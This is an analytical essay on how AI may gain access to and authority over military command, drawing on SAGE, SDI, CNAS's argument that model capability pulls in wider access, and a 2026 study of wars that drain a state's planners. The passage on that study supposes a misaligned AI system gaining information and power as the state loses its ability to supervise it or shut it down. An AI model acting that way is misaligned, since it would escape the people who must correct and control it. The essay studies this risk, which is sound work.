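People kept the main decisions. *Sage*, a paper by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, who worked on the system, describes more than 100 officers and airmen at each centre. The computer filtered what they saw, but they identified aircraft and committed weapons. In modern terms, SAGE was mostly decision support combined with automatic guidance.

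The reason for building it fits only part of the stepwise argument. In an Air Force film transcribed by the Computer History Museum (2017), the narrator warns that in a mass raid, bombers could arrive before anyone had worked out their tracks. The old methods were overwhelmed by the speed and number of attackers, but those attackers were crewed enemy bombers. An army could likewise automate its command to cope with an enemy's drones even if it had none of its own.

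SAGE did not gain wider authority as it aged. By the time it was fully operational, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. MIT Lincoln Laboratory says SAGE stayed in service until 1983, so a command system can outlast its purpose by 20 years without gaining authority over anything else.

The Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme, would have automated much more. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its advisory panel on battle-management computing, arguing that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions and that a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave programmers no time to fix it. The programme never produced an operational system, so even extreme pressure for speed did not lead to automated command in this case.

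### How capability attracts access

CNAS offers a third explanation, in which better models create pressure to give them more access. Its March 2026 paper lists three restrictions: intelligence models see limited data, planning models cannot carry out their plans, and models that help with cyber operations work in isolated environments. As the models improve, operators give up more by keeping each restriction.

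Suppose a staff takes an hour to write an order and half an hour to check it and enter it into the command system. A model that writes the order in one minute cuts the total from 90 minutes to 31, and people spend 30 of those minutes on checking and entry. Anyone who wants to go faster will look to shorten that step. Connecting the model directly to the command system would eliminate some copying, which does no harm, but it might also eliminate the last careful reading of the order.

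CNAS says wider access would bring large advantages, provided operators could be confident in the model's alignment. It expects trust to replace ability as the main limit on military AI. Doubts about alignment could therefore limit the use of even a very capable AI planner. It is unclear whether they will, since the Pentagon's 2026 strategy puts speed first.

War can also increase an AI's access by wearing out the people who would otherwise do the work. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) study civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts not fought directly between great powers. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. They argue that a long war drains staff and money from a fragile state, which then uses AI for intelligence, coordination and decisions. A misaligned system in those jobs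 would gain information and power just as the state was losing its ability to supervise it.

Suppose a headquarters loses 15 of its 40 planners. A model can do the missing planners' work, but the remaining 25 have to check it on top of doing their own. If they find a fault, there may be nobody who has both the legal authority to shut the system down and safe access to it. Kempkey and colleagues think conflicts that cause such losses could make this problem more likely, though they expect the effect to vary between conflicts.

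They call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses and do not estimate its probability. It holds only if weak states obtain highly capable AI, and leaders at war might prefer slower systems they know are reliable. AI could also strengthen a weak government by improving its records and reducing corruption. A state short of planners may also be short of good data and technicians, so a model might not be able to replace the planners. The argument looks strongest for a state that can rent a good model from abroad but cannot train people to supervise it.

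### The order of events since 2017

| Country | Weapons and drones | Headquarters software | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Four-drone armed swarm test in January 2026 | Maven from 2017; trials of plan-writing tools in 2025 | Headquarters software, compared with armed swarms |
| Ukraine | First large purchase of AI-enhanced drones in 2024 | GIS Arta before the 2022 invasion; planning chatbot nearing tests in August 2026 | Fires software, then guided drones, then planning |
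| Israel | Harpy from the early 1990s | Gospel and Lavender, reportedly used in Gaza from October 2023 | Weapons, by about 30 years |
| China | Little public evidence on timing | Army seeking to use language models in command and intelligence | Unknown |

CNAS's account fits the American record best, because Maven kept gaining data, functions and users after 2017. By April 2026, American doctrine described a role for AI that initiates actions in targeting. The armed swarm test three months earlier used only four drones, far too few to overwhelm a headquarters.

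The war in Ukraine provides more support for the stepwise argument. Ukraine's huge drone force helps produce more map entries than anyone can read, which is a good reason to want software that sorts them. But pilots still fly many of those drones, so the pressure to adopt such software comes more from the number of drones than from their autonomy. GIS Arta came earlier still and helped people direct ordinary artillery.

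Israel is the only one of the four where autonomous weapons clearly came first, but nothing public suggests that the Harpy led to Gospel or Lavender. The anonymous sources on those systems describe pressure to produce more targets, not difficulty coordinating loitering munitions. The outside evidence that China is interested in language models fits CNAS's account but cannot establish what caused that interest.

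Four countries are a small sample, and the dates are when outsiders learned of each system, which may be years after it entered service. Most of the headquarters software only informs or recommends, so the record is better evidence of how AI gained access to command than of how it might gain authority there. On this evidence, restricting autonomous weapons would not block the main route to automated command.

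Large swarms could still make the stepwise argument true later. If the orchestrator contest produces working software, it will test the argument. The argument would be stronger if officers who trusted that software with a fleet of drones then let it allocate crewed units. If the Pentagon first gives Maven the authority to allocate crewed units, it will have reached automated command without the swarms.
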